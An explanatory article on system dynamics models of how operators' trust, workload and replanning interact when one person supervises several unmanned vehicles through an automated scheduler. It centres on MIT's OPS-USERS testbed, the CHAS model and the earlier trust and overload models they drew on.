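# System dynamics models of operator trust and replanning in unmanned-vehicle scheduling

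## One operator, several vehicles and an automated scheduler

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. It still needs people to run it, often more than a comparable manned vehicle does. For about two decades, military planners have wanted to reverse this ratio so that one person can supervise several vehicles at once. Scheduling every vehicle's tasks by hand is too much for one person in a changing situation, so these designs include an automated scheduler, an algorithm that assigns tasks and proposes new schedules during the mission. The operator continues to decide whether to accept the proposed schedule or intervene.

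System dynamics models of operator trust simulate a person's decision whether to intervene in an automated scheduler's work. The Humans and Automation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the best-known ones in 2013, including the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model. In these models, the person's trust in the scheduler, workload and expectations of performance affect one another during a mission, and the simulation forecasts how often the person will intervene. Clare (2013), who presented the CHAS model in the doctoral thesis *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, wrote that such a model is useful because designers otherwise have to test each new interface or training method on human subjects, which is slow and expensive.

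This arrangement has since begun to be used outside the laboratory. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, November 2026) describes the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a US Department of War program for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. In Ukraine, according to *Групове керування дронами* (InternetUA, 2026), soldiers already supply front-line positions with one operator directing several drones. The operator marks a destination on a map, the system plots a route for each drone, and the operator flies by hand only at the end.

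### The OPS-USERS testbed

The MIT models grew out of experiments on one system, and its details affect what they can predict. OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance) simulates a search mission, though operators have also used its displays to run small real vehicles. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which thirty participants used one version of the system. Each operator had a fixed-wing search aircraft, a helicopter, a surface vessel and an armed aircraft. Missions lasted twenty minutes. Ten targets, either tanks or boats, moved slowly around the map on paths unknown to the operator. Sensors never missed a target in range or raised a false alarm, an optimistic assumption.

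The operator alone identified each target the vehicles found and approved every weapon launch. A simulated command center also sent the operator messages in a chat window, some with questions to answer and some with new rules of engagement, or orders about what to pursue and what to leave alone.

The scheduler uses an auction method called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. A processor on each vehicle picks the set of tasks with the highest reward for that vehicle and bids on each one. The bid is the number of points the task would add to the score of the vehicle's own plan. Neighboring vehicles then exchange their bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The vehicles alternate between bidding and exchanging bids until the assignments stop changing. For example, if a search task in a far corner of the map would add 8 points to the helicopter's plan but only 5 to that of the slower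 boat, the helicopter gets the task.

Such an auction always ends with each task claimed by at most one vehicle. It is quick, and it can continue if the link to the ground station fails. But it cannot guarantee the best schedule, and an operator will sometimes find the fleet's behavior hard to predict because it results from many local bids.

Operators in OPS-USERS cannot steer or task individual vehicles. Under its goal-based control, they tell the fleet what to achieve, and the vehicles determine among themselves which one goes where. The system has no manual mode, and it has no fully automatic mode either, because the scheduler cannot change the overall plan without the operator's approval. In most earlier studies of trust in automation, a person who distrusted the system could switch it off. Clare points out that OPS-USERS operators cannot choose between automatic and manual control,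 so a model has to explain when and how they intervene to guide the automation.

The operator can intervene in four ways. The first is to create a search task by marking an area on the map for the vehicles to search. The second is to replan, which means asking the scheduler for a new schedule, judging it and accepting or rejecting it. The third, available while judging a schedule, is a what-if assignment, which forces one chosen task into the schedule if the vehicles can manage it. The fourth, available only in some versions of the interface, is to change the scheduler's priorities by switching any of five goals on or off: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. In the score the scheduler uses to rank plans, a goal has a weight of 1.0 when it is on and 0.05 when it is off, except for destroying targets, which has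 a weight of zero when off. These settings have side effects that a busy operator could easily overlook. For example, when area coverage is the priority, the vehicles follow their built-in search pattern and do not carry out the operator's search tasks.

### One replanning episode

Five minutes into one of the missions, the operator receives a message to search the two southern quadrants of the map. The operator marks a search task in the southeast. The vehicles do not go there yet, because a new task has no effect until the operator accepts a schedule that contains it. The interface displays a reminder to replan.

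A small graph plots the score of the current schedule against the predicted score of the scheduler's latest proposal. When the proposal scores at least 5% better, the Replan button turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds. The operator can press the button at any time, even without an alert. The scheduler calculates the improvement with its own scoring formula, so a proposal that triggers the alert may not serve the mission better as the operator understands it.

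Pressing the button opens a comparison screen with three shapes. The gray shape represents the current schedule and the green one the scheduler's proposal. Between them, a blue working copy starts out identical to the proposal. A grid in the upper part of each shape shows roughly which areas the vehicles would search, and ladders show what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. If, for example, the southeastern search is missing, the operator drags it into the blue shape, the scheduler recalculates, and the shape changes. The new schedule may include the search but drop another task, since four vehicles cannot do everything. If the scheduler cannot fit the search in, the screen does not show why, and participants suggested adding an explanation.

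The operator then presses Accept to send the vehicles a prioritized list of tasks to divide among themselves, or Cancel to keep the old schedule. In an earlier master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) rated this division of labor on a scale from −2 (all machine) to 2 (all human). Running the process scored 2, because the operator decides when to replan and when to stop. Generating schedules scored −1. The final choice scored 1, because the scheduler proposes a single solution but cannot veto the operator's decision.

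### Why the operator is there, and what trust has to do with it

The usual reason for letting a person overrule the scheduler, even though it calculates much faster, is that optimization algorithms are brittle. They account only for the variables, goals and constraints that their designers thought important and managed to quantify, which may not include changes in the weather, a broken vehicle or a new order. The automated search in OPS-USERS also looks only a short way ahead, so it can neglect remote parts of the map where targets are likely to be. Cummings, How and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, found that people could add value to the scheduler, though not on tasks that called for precise and rapid calculation.

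People also notice the brittleness. In an experiment on the testbed, described in Clare's master's thesis, about 35% of participants reported frustration with the scheduler, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

The MIT work follows the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude rather than a behavior, a model that infers it from clicks can be wrong. Someone may distrust a schedule but accept it because they lack time. The MIT models express trust as a percentage from 0 to 100.

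Too little or too much trust in the scheduler lowers performance. Operators with too little trust may spend too much time replanning and adjusting schedules, which leaves less time to identify targets. Those with too much may accept a schedule without looking for evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. In other fields, overtrust has contributed to costly and deadly accidents. The damage is less dramatic in a search mission, where the vehicles keep flying but leave areas unsearched that an alert operator would have pointed out. The right amount of trust depends on how good the scheduler is, which a new operator has to learn during the mission.

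The other quantity the models track closely is workload, the demand that tasks make on a person's mental resources. The MIT studies approximate it by utilization, the share of mission time in which the operator is busy. Clare and colleagues counted an operator as busy while creating search tasks, replanning, identifying targets, approving launches or using the chat window, so an operator who spent twelve minutes of a twenty-minute mission on these activities had a utilization of 60%. The measure is crude because it treats routine clicking and hard choices alike and counts watching the map as rest, but it is convenient because software can log it throughout a mission without interrupting anybody.

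### Stocks, flows and loops

Trust affects how often people intervene. Interventions affect both their workload and the progress of the search, and the progress of the search affects their trust. System dynamics, which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester developed around 1960 to study industrial firms, is a method for simulating circles of this kind. Its vocabulary is easiest to learn on something smaller, such as the operator's unanswered chat messages. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

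The pile of unanswered messages is a **stock**, a quantity that accumulates. Arriving messages are a **flow** into it and replies are a flow out of it. With $B$ for the stock, $a$ for arrivals per minute and $r$ for replies per minute, the simulation computes, over and over, for each small step of time $\Delta t$:

$$B_{\text{new}} = B_{\text{old}} + (a - r)\,\Delta t$$

If two messages arrive and three are answered per minute, a queue of ten shrinks to nine after one minute. The CHAS model does this kind of calculation eight times per simulated second.

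People do not react to the true state of affairs, however, but to their impression of it, which lags behind. Modelers commonly represent the lag by **exponential smoothing**. Let $P$ be the number of messages that the operator believes are waiting. At each step $P$ closes a fixed fraction of its distance from the truth:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}} + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,(B - P_{\text{old}})$$

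The time constant $\tau$ determines how quickly the operator's impression changes. If the pile jumps from 4 to 10 and stays there, and $\tau$ is two minutes, the impression reaches about 7.8 after two minutes, which is 63% of the way, and about 9.2 after four. A longer time constant makes the impression slower to react but steadier, since a brief flurry of messages barely changes it. The same formula can describe trust that moves gradually toward the level that recent performance warrants, and a long time constant then gives trust a lot of inertia. Modelers sometimes chain three of these steps, each with a third of the total delay. The impression then barely moves at first and catches up later, which fits how people notice a change.

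An operator who believes that many messages are waiting types faster, so more replies go out and the pile shrinks. This is a **balancing loop**, which counteracts the change that started it. But hurried replies contain mistakes, which prompt follow-up questions, and the pile grows. This is a **reinforcing loop**, which amplifies whatever change started it. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of links in which an increase in one quantity causes a decrease in the next, and reinforcing if it has an even number of them, including zero.

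Both loops run at once, and the dominant one can change during a single simulation. Hurrying helps a moderately busy operator catch up but puts an overloaded one further behind. An operator who perceives the backlog with a delay keeps hurrying after it has cleared.

The simulation computes the pile and the operator's impression of it. The arrival rate and the time constant are exogenous, meaning that they have to come from outside the simulation. Modelers can measure some exogenous inputs, but they may have to estimate others, such as a person's initial trust, by adjusting the value until the simulated curve lies close to the recorded one. Each value set this way helps the model match old data, and to that extent the match is not a prediction.

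### What a successful prediction would look like

R-squared and root mean square error (RMSE) are common measures of how closely the simulated curve matches the recorded data. R-squared (the coefficient of determination) is the share of the variation in the data that the simulated curve accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). RMSE is the typical gap between the two curves in the units of the data, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap. A high R-squared is easy to get for a quantity that can only rise, such as the share of the map searched so far, because almost any rising curve will resemble it. The rate of replanning goes up and down during a mission, so matching it is a much harder test of the model.

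The most important test here is whether a model of this kind can predict when people will replan, and whether that prediction is useful to a designer. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other. Somebody deciding how often an alert should sound may need only the average number of replans per mission, and could use a model that gets their timing wrong. A model with enough adjustable parameters, on the other hand, might fit past data closely and then fail on the first new interface. Clare therefore wanted the model not only to fit the data well but also to predict how changes in system design and operator training would affect both the people and the system.

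## Models of trust and of overload before 2013

The MIT models drew on two older bodies of research. Psychologists working with simulated factories had measured how an operator's trust in automation rises and falls, and management researchers studying disasters had modeled how people lose control when small problems pile up. Nelson Repenning, who co-wrote the disaster model described below, sat on the committee for Clare's CHAS thesis, in which Clare thanks him for his help with system dynamics.

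### Trust that changes from trial to trial

In the early 1990s John Lee, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, and his adviser Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. The operator could control each of the plant's two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, a pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. The operators rated the plant's predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it, on a ten-point scale.

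Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the trust ratings:

$$T(t) = \phi_1 T(t-1) + A_1\left[P(t) + \phi_2 P(t-1)\right] + A_2\left[F(t) + \phi_3 F(t-1)\right] + a(t)$$

Here $T(t)$ is trust on trial $t$, $P$ is the plant's performance, $F$ is the fault and $a$ is random variation. The weights $A_1$ and $A_2$ determine how strongly performance and faults affect trust, while $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ adjust the influence of the previous trial. The coefficient $\phi_1$ is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next.

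This carry-over gives trust inertia, so trust takes several trials to fall and to recover. Suppose that $\phi_1$ is 0.5, that $\phi_3$ is zero and that a fault lasting one trial lowers the operator's trust by 2 points. Over the next three trials the loss shrinks to 1 point, then 0.5, then 0.25, although the pump is working perfectly again. If the fault persists instead, the loss grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and levels off near 4.

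The equation goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, according to Moray's explanation as reported in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998). Raeth and Reising's own model, built for the US Air Force, extended the equation to combat pilots and added a term for danger and a weighted average over many past moments. They based these additions on their reading of the literature because they needed a model for a cockpit demonstration, which they hoped would bring in funding for experiments to test the model.

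One weakness of the 1992 experiment is its instructions, which told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance" on the four criteria. Dekarske and colleagues note that this may have led people to tie their trust ratings to performance and ignore outside causes. In their own experiment, 80 people searched a hidden grid alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the objects they had found. Past trust helped to predict present trust, though not equally in every situation. A time-series model predicted trust better than an ordinary regression in the group whose searchers changed in capability from trial to trial, but it improved prediction of the next rating only moderately.

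The equation also treats a rise and a fall in performance alike. Later experiments found that failures lower trust more than successes raise it, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* notes. The separate fault term captures some of this difference, since a fault can lower trust more than the lost output alone would.

### When people take over by hand

Trust alone did not explain who switched to manual control. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump may still leave it on if they expect to do worse by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, therefore also had operators rate their confidence in their own manual control. He and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994. The resulting rule is that people tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to take over when it is lower.

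A time-series model in Lee's dissertation, based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. These figures somewhat overstate how well trust and self-confidence predict use, because the 1994 model also used the operator's previous use of automation as a predictor, and people who rarely change their settings are easy to predict. But a further experiment gave the same result with different faults, and the individual biases corresponded to the participants' general attitudes toward automation.

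In another of Lee's experiments, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Low trust can therefore use up an operator's attention even while the automation stays on. This matters for a system like OPS-USERS, whose automation is always on.

*The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* refers to a small body of work suggesting that the combination of trust and self-confidence affects whether people turn automation on, while the automation's accuracy and task difficulty do not. Accuracy presumably still matters indirectly, since faults lower trust.

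### Gao and Lee's model of reliance

A regression summarizes what people did but doesn't explain how they came to do it. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) instead simulated the operator's decisions. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference for one option over another builds up over time until it crosses a threshold.

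Their simulated operator begins with a belief about how capable the automation is. Let $C_A$ be its true capability and $B_A$ the operator's estimate. While the operator can see how the automation is doing, the estimate moves toward the truth:

$$B_A(n) = B_A(n-1) + \frac{1}{b_1}\left[C_A(n-1) - B_A(n-1)\right]$$

The constant $b_1$ describes the display. At $b_1 = 1$ the operator learns the true capability within one step, and larger values represent displays that convey it poorly. When the operator cannot see the automation's performance, the estimate drifts back toward the initial belief:

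$$B_A(n) = B_A(n-1) + \frac{1}{b_0}\left[B_A(0) - B_A(n-1)\right]$$

A matching pair of equations produces $B_M$, the operator's estimate of their own ability in manual control. Trust $T$ and self-confidence $S$ then follow these beliefs with a further delay, and the difference between them is the preference $P$ for automation:

$$T(n) = (1-s)\,T(n-1) + s\,B_A(n) + \varepsilon$$
$$S(n) = (1-s)\,S(n-1) + s\,B_M(n) + \varepsilon$$
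$$P(n) = T(n) - S(n)$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is random noise, drawn separately for trust and self-confidence. An operator using automatic control switches to manual when $P$ falls below $-\theta$, and switches back only when $P$ rises above $+\theta$. Between these limits the operator keeps the current mode, so small changes in preference do not cause constant switching.

A worked example shows the delays. It uses values from Gao and Lee ($b_1 = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.27$) and ignores the noise. Trust starts at 1.0 and self-confidence stays at 0.7. (These two numbers and the size of the fault are invented.) A fault then cuts the automation's capability from 1.0 to 0.2. Trust falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35 over the next four steps. It drops below self-confidence at the second step, but the operator takes over only at the fourth, when the preference reaches −0.35. If the fault ends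 then and the operator can see that it has, trust takes seven more steps to rise far enough above self-confidence for the operator to switch back.

If the operator can see the automation's performance only while it is switched on, switching back takes far longer, because an operator who has stopped using the automation has no evidence that it has recovered. With $b_0 = 50$, another value from the 2006 paper, switching back in this example would take about 160 steps. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and incompletely in others.

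Gao and Lee compared the model with data from an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant for 38 trials of four minutes each. Some heard continuous sounds linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. On two of the three days, after some fault-free trials, increasingly large faults affected either automatic or manual control. The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much operators relied on automation in the four conditions. Its trust curves correlated with the operators' ratings at 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlation was only 0.47 in one condition, which Gao and Lee attribute mostly to one participant whose confidence collapsed when the faults began.

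Gao and Lee fitted some of the model's six parameters to these same data, so the percentages measure fit, not prediction. Their tests of individual parameters are more informative. In the condition where operators heard the plant and had manual faults first, the model accounted for 79% of the variance. Setting $s$ to 1, which removes the inertia from the trust equation, lowered this only to 77%, but setting the threshold $\theta$ to zero lowered it to 6%. Operators in the experiment nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode, whereas simulated operators without a threshold kept switching back and forth. The data therefore strongly supported a threshold but provided little evidence about how slowly trust itself changes, partly because the belief equation already adds a delay.

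Clare says that Gao and Lee's trust constant works in the opposite direction to the one in the CHAS model, and the original equations confirm this. Gao and Lee's $s$ is the fraction of the remaining gap that trust closes at each step, so increasing it reduces inertia. The CHAS constant $\tau$ is a length of time, and trust changes more slowly when it is larger. Both constants can be used in the same exponential smoothing formula, with $s = \Delta t/\tau$. An $s$ of 0.5, which Gao and Lee adopted from the 1992 experiment, corresponds to a time constant of two steps.

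### Overload and the tipping point

Neither Lee and Moray's equation nor Gao and Lee's simulation includes workload, so the operators they model can always carry out what they decide to do. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) examined what happens when people cannot keep up.

Rudolph and Repenning wanted to know how ordinary interruptions could add up to a catastrophe. Their main example is the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Both planes had been diverted there after a bomb attack closed their destination airport. The KLM crew had to deal with narrow runways, garbled radio messages, drifting cloud and a strict limit on their duty time. None of these problems was especially new to them, but they kept coming, and the captain eventually began his takeoff without clearance.

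Their model resembles the pile of chat messages in the previous section, with interruptions arriving at a rate $a$ and a stock $I$ of those still pending. The model counts interruptions in mental steps, so an aircraft with severe mechanical problems adds more to the stock than a routine arrival does. An interruption that somebody handles wrongly stays in the stock. If people want to clear the stock within a time $D$ and normally resolve $R$ interruptions per minute, their stress is the pace they need divided by their normal pace:

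$$\text{stress} = \frac{I/D}{R}$$

With $D$ at one minute and $R$ at 10, as in the model, 20 pending interruptions produce a stress of 2. Stress then determines the rate at which people resolve interruptions correctly, so the stock changes by

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a - R\,f(\text{stress})$$

The function $f$ is an inverted U, so performance rises with stress to a peak and then declines. Psychologists call this the Yerkes-Dodson law, after two researchers who gave electric shocks of different strengths to mice in a maze in 1908. Critics doubt that the finding holds much beyond the original experiments and consider its concepts vague, since psychologists have applied the curve to anxiety, motivation, memory and much else. Rudolph and Repenning answer that studies that fail to find the curve often concern strain over weeks or months, whereas studies of tasks under heavy time pressure tend to support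 it. Their main result, that a tipping point exists, requires only that mounting stress eventually lowers performance.

In laboratory studies of the curve, the experimenter sets the level of stress, but in the model, stress depends on how much unfinished work people have. The rising side of the curve therefore creates a balancing loop, because more unfinished work makes people work faster, while the falling side creates a reinforcing loop, because more unfinished work slows them down.

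As an invented example, suppose that 8 interruptions arrive per minute and that people resolve 8 per minute with either 7 or 20 pending. With 19 pending, they resolve slightly more than 8 per minute and the backlog shrinks toward 7, but with 21 they resolve slightly fewer and it grows without limit. The tipping point, where people lose control, is therefore 20, well beyond the peak of the curve. People between the peak and the tipping point are working below their best but will still recover, because they resolve interruptions faster than new ones arrive.

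Rudolph and Repenning tested the simulated system by raising the arrival rate for one minute. The system recovered from a 100% increase. After a 120% increase, performance rose briefly, fell below the arrival rate at about minute seven and then collapsed, long after the extra arrivals had stopped. Irregular arrivals could also cause a collapse. In two runs that both averaged 10 arrivals per minute, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 made the system collapse soon after the first hour. The closer people work to their capacity, the smaller the surge that causes a collapse. Until then, their experience suggests that a little more effort will always be enough.

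Rudolph and Repenning built the model from case studies and psychological research, without fitting it to performance records. It shows what follows if unfinished work accumulates and stress eventually impairs people, but not the point at which a particular operator's performance would collapse.

### Without a manual mode

Other researchers had simulated operators of several vehicles, in some cases event by event, but Clare criticized earlier models for, among other things, lacking feedback among important factors and omitting qualitative variables such as trust. The older models of trust and of overload included both feedback and qualitative variables, but neither kind of model fits collaborative scheduling without changes.

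Gao and Lee's simulated operator switches between automatic and manual control when a preference crosses a threshold. Operators in OPS-USERS have no such choice, and Gao and Lee warned that this division does not apply to many systems. The MIT group kept the slowly changing trust and used it to determine how often the operator intervenes. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (2013), by Fei Gao (not the Ji Gao of the 2006 model), Clare and colleagues, operators with less trust in a route planner take over robots more often. The CHAS trust equation serves the same purpose for search tasks and replanning.

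The threshold contributed most to the fit in 2006, and a model without it cannot rely on that result. The 2013 robot model also has no separate variable for self-confidence, so it does not distinguish operators who intervene because they distrust the automation from those who intervene only because they think highly of their own skill. Better information about the planner might change the behavior of only the first group.

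The disaster model needs a different adjustment because Rudolph and Repenning assume that people must resolve every interruption to survive, and they explicitly leave out nuisances such as e-mail. An OPS-USERS operator can ignore a chat message or put off replanning while the vehicles keep flying, and creates part of the workload by choosing to intervene. Utilization also cannot exceed 100%, however many tasks are waiting, while a stock of unfinished work can keep growing. Gao and colleagues adopted the side of the inverted U where added workload lowers performance, but not the stock of unfinished work. In their robot model, interventions lose value once workload exceeds about 70%, so an overloaded operator contributes less to the search, but no backlog remains to keep performance down after the workload falls. The CHAS model also has an overload curve.

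## What operators did in the experiments of 2010 to 2012

The MIT group had seen operators overloaded by frequent replanning on its own testbed before it modeled overload. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often OPS-USERS prompted operators to replan. The scheduler could produce a new schedule within seconds, but the interface held back the green button and the alert sound until 30, 45 or 120 seconds had passed. A ten-minute mission therefore allowed about 20, 13 or 5 prompts. Operators could ignore a prompt or replan without one.

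More frequent prompts raised utilization and lowered overall system performance. Operators who replanned when the interface prompted them, whom the researchers called "Consenters", performed better and had a lower workload than the others. At least a third of the operators ignored the set intervals, and people generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before replanning. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators who ignore the prompts and replan rapidly at their own pace increase their workload and keep the vehicles from working at full capacity.

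The evidence about the prompts is stronger than the evidence about consenting. The experimenters set the prompt interval, so frequent prompts probably did cause the harm. But operators chose whether to follow the prompts, and those who did may have differed in other ways. People with video game experience cooperated more with the scheduler and performed better, but perhaps they simply found the interface easier. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude toward unmanned aircraft.

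A Consenter agrees to look at a schedule when the interface suggests it, but doesn't necessarily trust the scheduler and may still reject the schedule as bad.

### Letting operators set the interval

One remedy for badly timed prompts is to let people choose the timing. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that set the prompt interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turned the prompts off. Each person flew three fifteen-minute missions. The dial started at 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third, in varying order.

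Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but they tended to stay near the starting value. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30 seconds, 45 seconds when it started at 45, and 93 seconds when it started at 120. How often they pressed the Replan button did not differ significantly between the three starting values (p = 0.466). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were involved, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Operators therefore seem to have replanned at their own preferred pace whatever the starting value, although those who chose longer prompt intervals also tended to replan less often.

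Utilization did not differ significantly between the starting values either, whereas shorter fixed intervals had raised it in 2010. Performance did differ, with operators finding the fewest targets and tracking them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds, and destroying the most hostile targets when it started at 45. Operators replanned at much the same average pace in each case, so the number of replans cannot easily explain these differences. The alerts may have distracted operators, but the experiment did not test this.

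*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, another report on adjustable prompts, found that the system destroyed more targets as replanning increased but tracked them less well. A model could therefore correctly predict how often operators replan and still be wrong about how replanning affects the mission.

### The experiment with adjustable priorities

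Operators in 2010 had complaints besides timing. One wrote that "the algorithm does its own thing most of the time". In the master's thesis, Clare responded to such complaints by letting operators change the scheduler's priorities during the mission. Clare expected this to improve performance, shorten replanning, reduce workload and make operators more satisfied with the schedules.

The thirty participants were MIT students and researchers, 21 men and 9 women, with an average age of 21. Only one had military experience. They worked through a tutorial, practiced for fifteen minutes and had to pass a short test. The best performer would receive a $100 gift card. Ten people used an interface with fixed priorities, ten could switch on any combination of the scheduler's five goals with checkboxes, and ten could select only one goal at a time with radio buttons.

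Each operator flew two missions. In the standard mission, the orders throughout were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the dynamic mission, the orders changed every five minutes. Operators first had to cover as much area as possible without destroying anything, then search the two southern quadrants, then track all targets closely, and finally destroy all hostile targets.

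Clare and colleagues found no significant difference between the three interfaces in area covered, targets found, tracking time or hostile targets destroyed over the whole mission. Utilization and the average time spent on the schedule comparison screen did not differ significantly either. In the first five minutes of the dynamic mission, operators with radio buttons found more targets than the others, perhaps because they had to commit the scheduler to a single goal. But the only three operators who destroyed a target when orders forbade it also had radio buttons. The radio button group changed the priorities 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for the checkbox group.

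People with checkboxes rated their own performance and confidence highest, and they answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups, but their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans was not significantly different. There were still complaints even though they could change the priorities, and one person wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The kind of mission mattered more than the interface. Operators found 11% more targets in the dynamic mission (p = 0.005), although they were busier and spent more time comparing schedules. The new orders in that mission may have helped them see what to concentrate on, or merely reminded them that they had goals to pursue. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

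### Missions with high and low coverage

For the doctoral thesis, Clare reexamined the sixty missions to find out how the best differed from the worst. The software had logged area coverage and targets found every minute, and Clare divided the operators' actions into ten two-minute intervals. Average utilization across all missions fell from about 60% at the start to 30% at the end. Operators tried a what-if assignment with 17% of the proposed schedules at first and about a third after five minutes.

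Clare then used cluster analysis, which groups cases with similar values, to divide the sixty missions by the area they had covered by the end. This produced groups of 11 missions with high coverage, 23 with medium coverage and 26 with low coverage. Clare compared only the high and low groups. A second analysis sorted the same missions by targets found and compared the 14 best with the 13 worst.

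The table gives the p-value for each difference between the high and low groups.

| Measure | Missions grouped by area covered | Missions grouped by targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replans | 0.003 (more in high group) | 0.764 |
| Time spent on each replan | 0.022 (less in high group) | 0.541 |
| Search tasks created | below 0.001 (more in high group) | 0.504 |
| Use of what-if assignments | 0.062 | 0.791 |
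| Changes to the scheduler's priorities | 0.759 | 0.107 |
| Utilization | 0.125 | 0.026 |

In the high-coverage missions, operators replanned more often, spent less time on each schedule and created more search tasks. They did all this without a significant increase in utilization. Quick decisions can make up for frequent ones: ten replans of six seconds each take one minute, and so do six replans of ten seconds each. (These numbers are invented.)

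This result is consistent with the 2010 finding that frequent prompts were harmful. The interface in the later experiment had no fixed prompt interval, and operators could replan often when they had a reason to, such as a new search task.

The p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Thirty people flew the sixty missions, so at least seven must appear twice among the 37 missions in the coverage comparison, but Clare tested these missions as if a different person had flown each one. Clare also compared five kinds of operator action in each of the two analyses, and with ten comparisons, one or two could easily be significant by chance. A strict correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The differences in replanning and search tasks would still be significant, but the difference in time per replan would not.

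### From dissatisfaction to a hypothesis about trust

Clare wanted to know why some operators intervened more. The experiment did not measure trust, but after each mission the operators rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans from 1 to 5. Clare used this rating as a stand-in for trust, reasoning that satisfying the operator's goals is a key part of Lee and See's definition of trust.

Satisfaction was lower in the high-coverage group than in the low-coverage group (p = 0.007). Less satisfied operators also created more search tasks (a moderate correlation of −0.394, p = 0.002). When Clare compared coverage across the satisfaction ratings from all missions, including the middle group, the relationship was weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

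Doubting this scheduler could be useful because each vehicle plans its search only four waypoints ahead. Cummings and colleagues explain in their paper on decentralized control that planning is limited this way because the number of possible search routes grows exponentially with their length. In their experiment, people who guided the scheduler improved the system's performance by up to 50%.

Clare combined these findings into a dynamic hypothesis, the system dynamics term for a working theory of how feedback produces the observed behavior. Operators start with some level of trust in the scheduler. Good operators notice its short-sightedness, and their trust falls to an appropriate level early in the mission. They then create more search tasks and replan more often, so the vehicles cover more ground. Poor operators adjust too late and leave the vehicles to search by themselves for longer.

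Clare compared this with anchoring and adjustment, the tendency to estimate a number by starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. An operator whose initial trust is too high might likewise lower it too little or too slowly. This suggests that performance could be improved by training that gives people more realistic initial expectations of the scheduler, or by an interface that gives them better feedback so that they adjust faster.

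### How well the data support the hypothesis

Satisfaction is a doubtful measure of trust because the operators rated plans they had already seen, while trust concerns what the scheduler will do. An operator who expects little from the scheduler but corrects it skillfully may be satisfied with the resulting schedules, and one with high standards may be dissatisfied with a scheduler they would still rely on.

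Operators also gave the rating after the behavior it is supposed to explain. Low trust may have made them intervene, but frequent intervention could also have made them dissatisfied, because an operator who creates many search tasks and replans often has more opportunities to see the scheduler leave a task out. Ambitious operators might also both intervene more and be harder to please, without either causing the other. The command center ordered some of the search tasks, so part of the difference may reflect how diligently people followed orders.

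Clare formed the groups by outcome, which makes these explanations hard to tell apart. Comparing the best missions with the worst shows what went along with high coverage, but not what would happen if a particular operator trusted the scheduler less. The comparison also pooled all thirty people, who had used three interfaces in two kinds of mission. This is a particular problem because the vehicles ignored search tasks whenever area coverage was the scheduler's priority. For part of some missions, creating search tasks therefore could not have increased coverage in the way the hypothesis assumes.

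The choice of area coverage as the outcome matters even more. None of the five kinds of operator action differed significantly between the missions with the most targets found and those with the fewest. Utilization did differ significantly, but this is hard to interpret because every target found gives the operator something to identify. High-coverage missions did not yield significantly more targets than low-coverage ones (p = 0.587).

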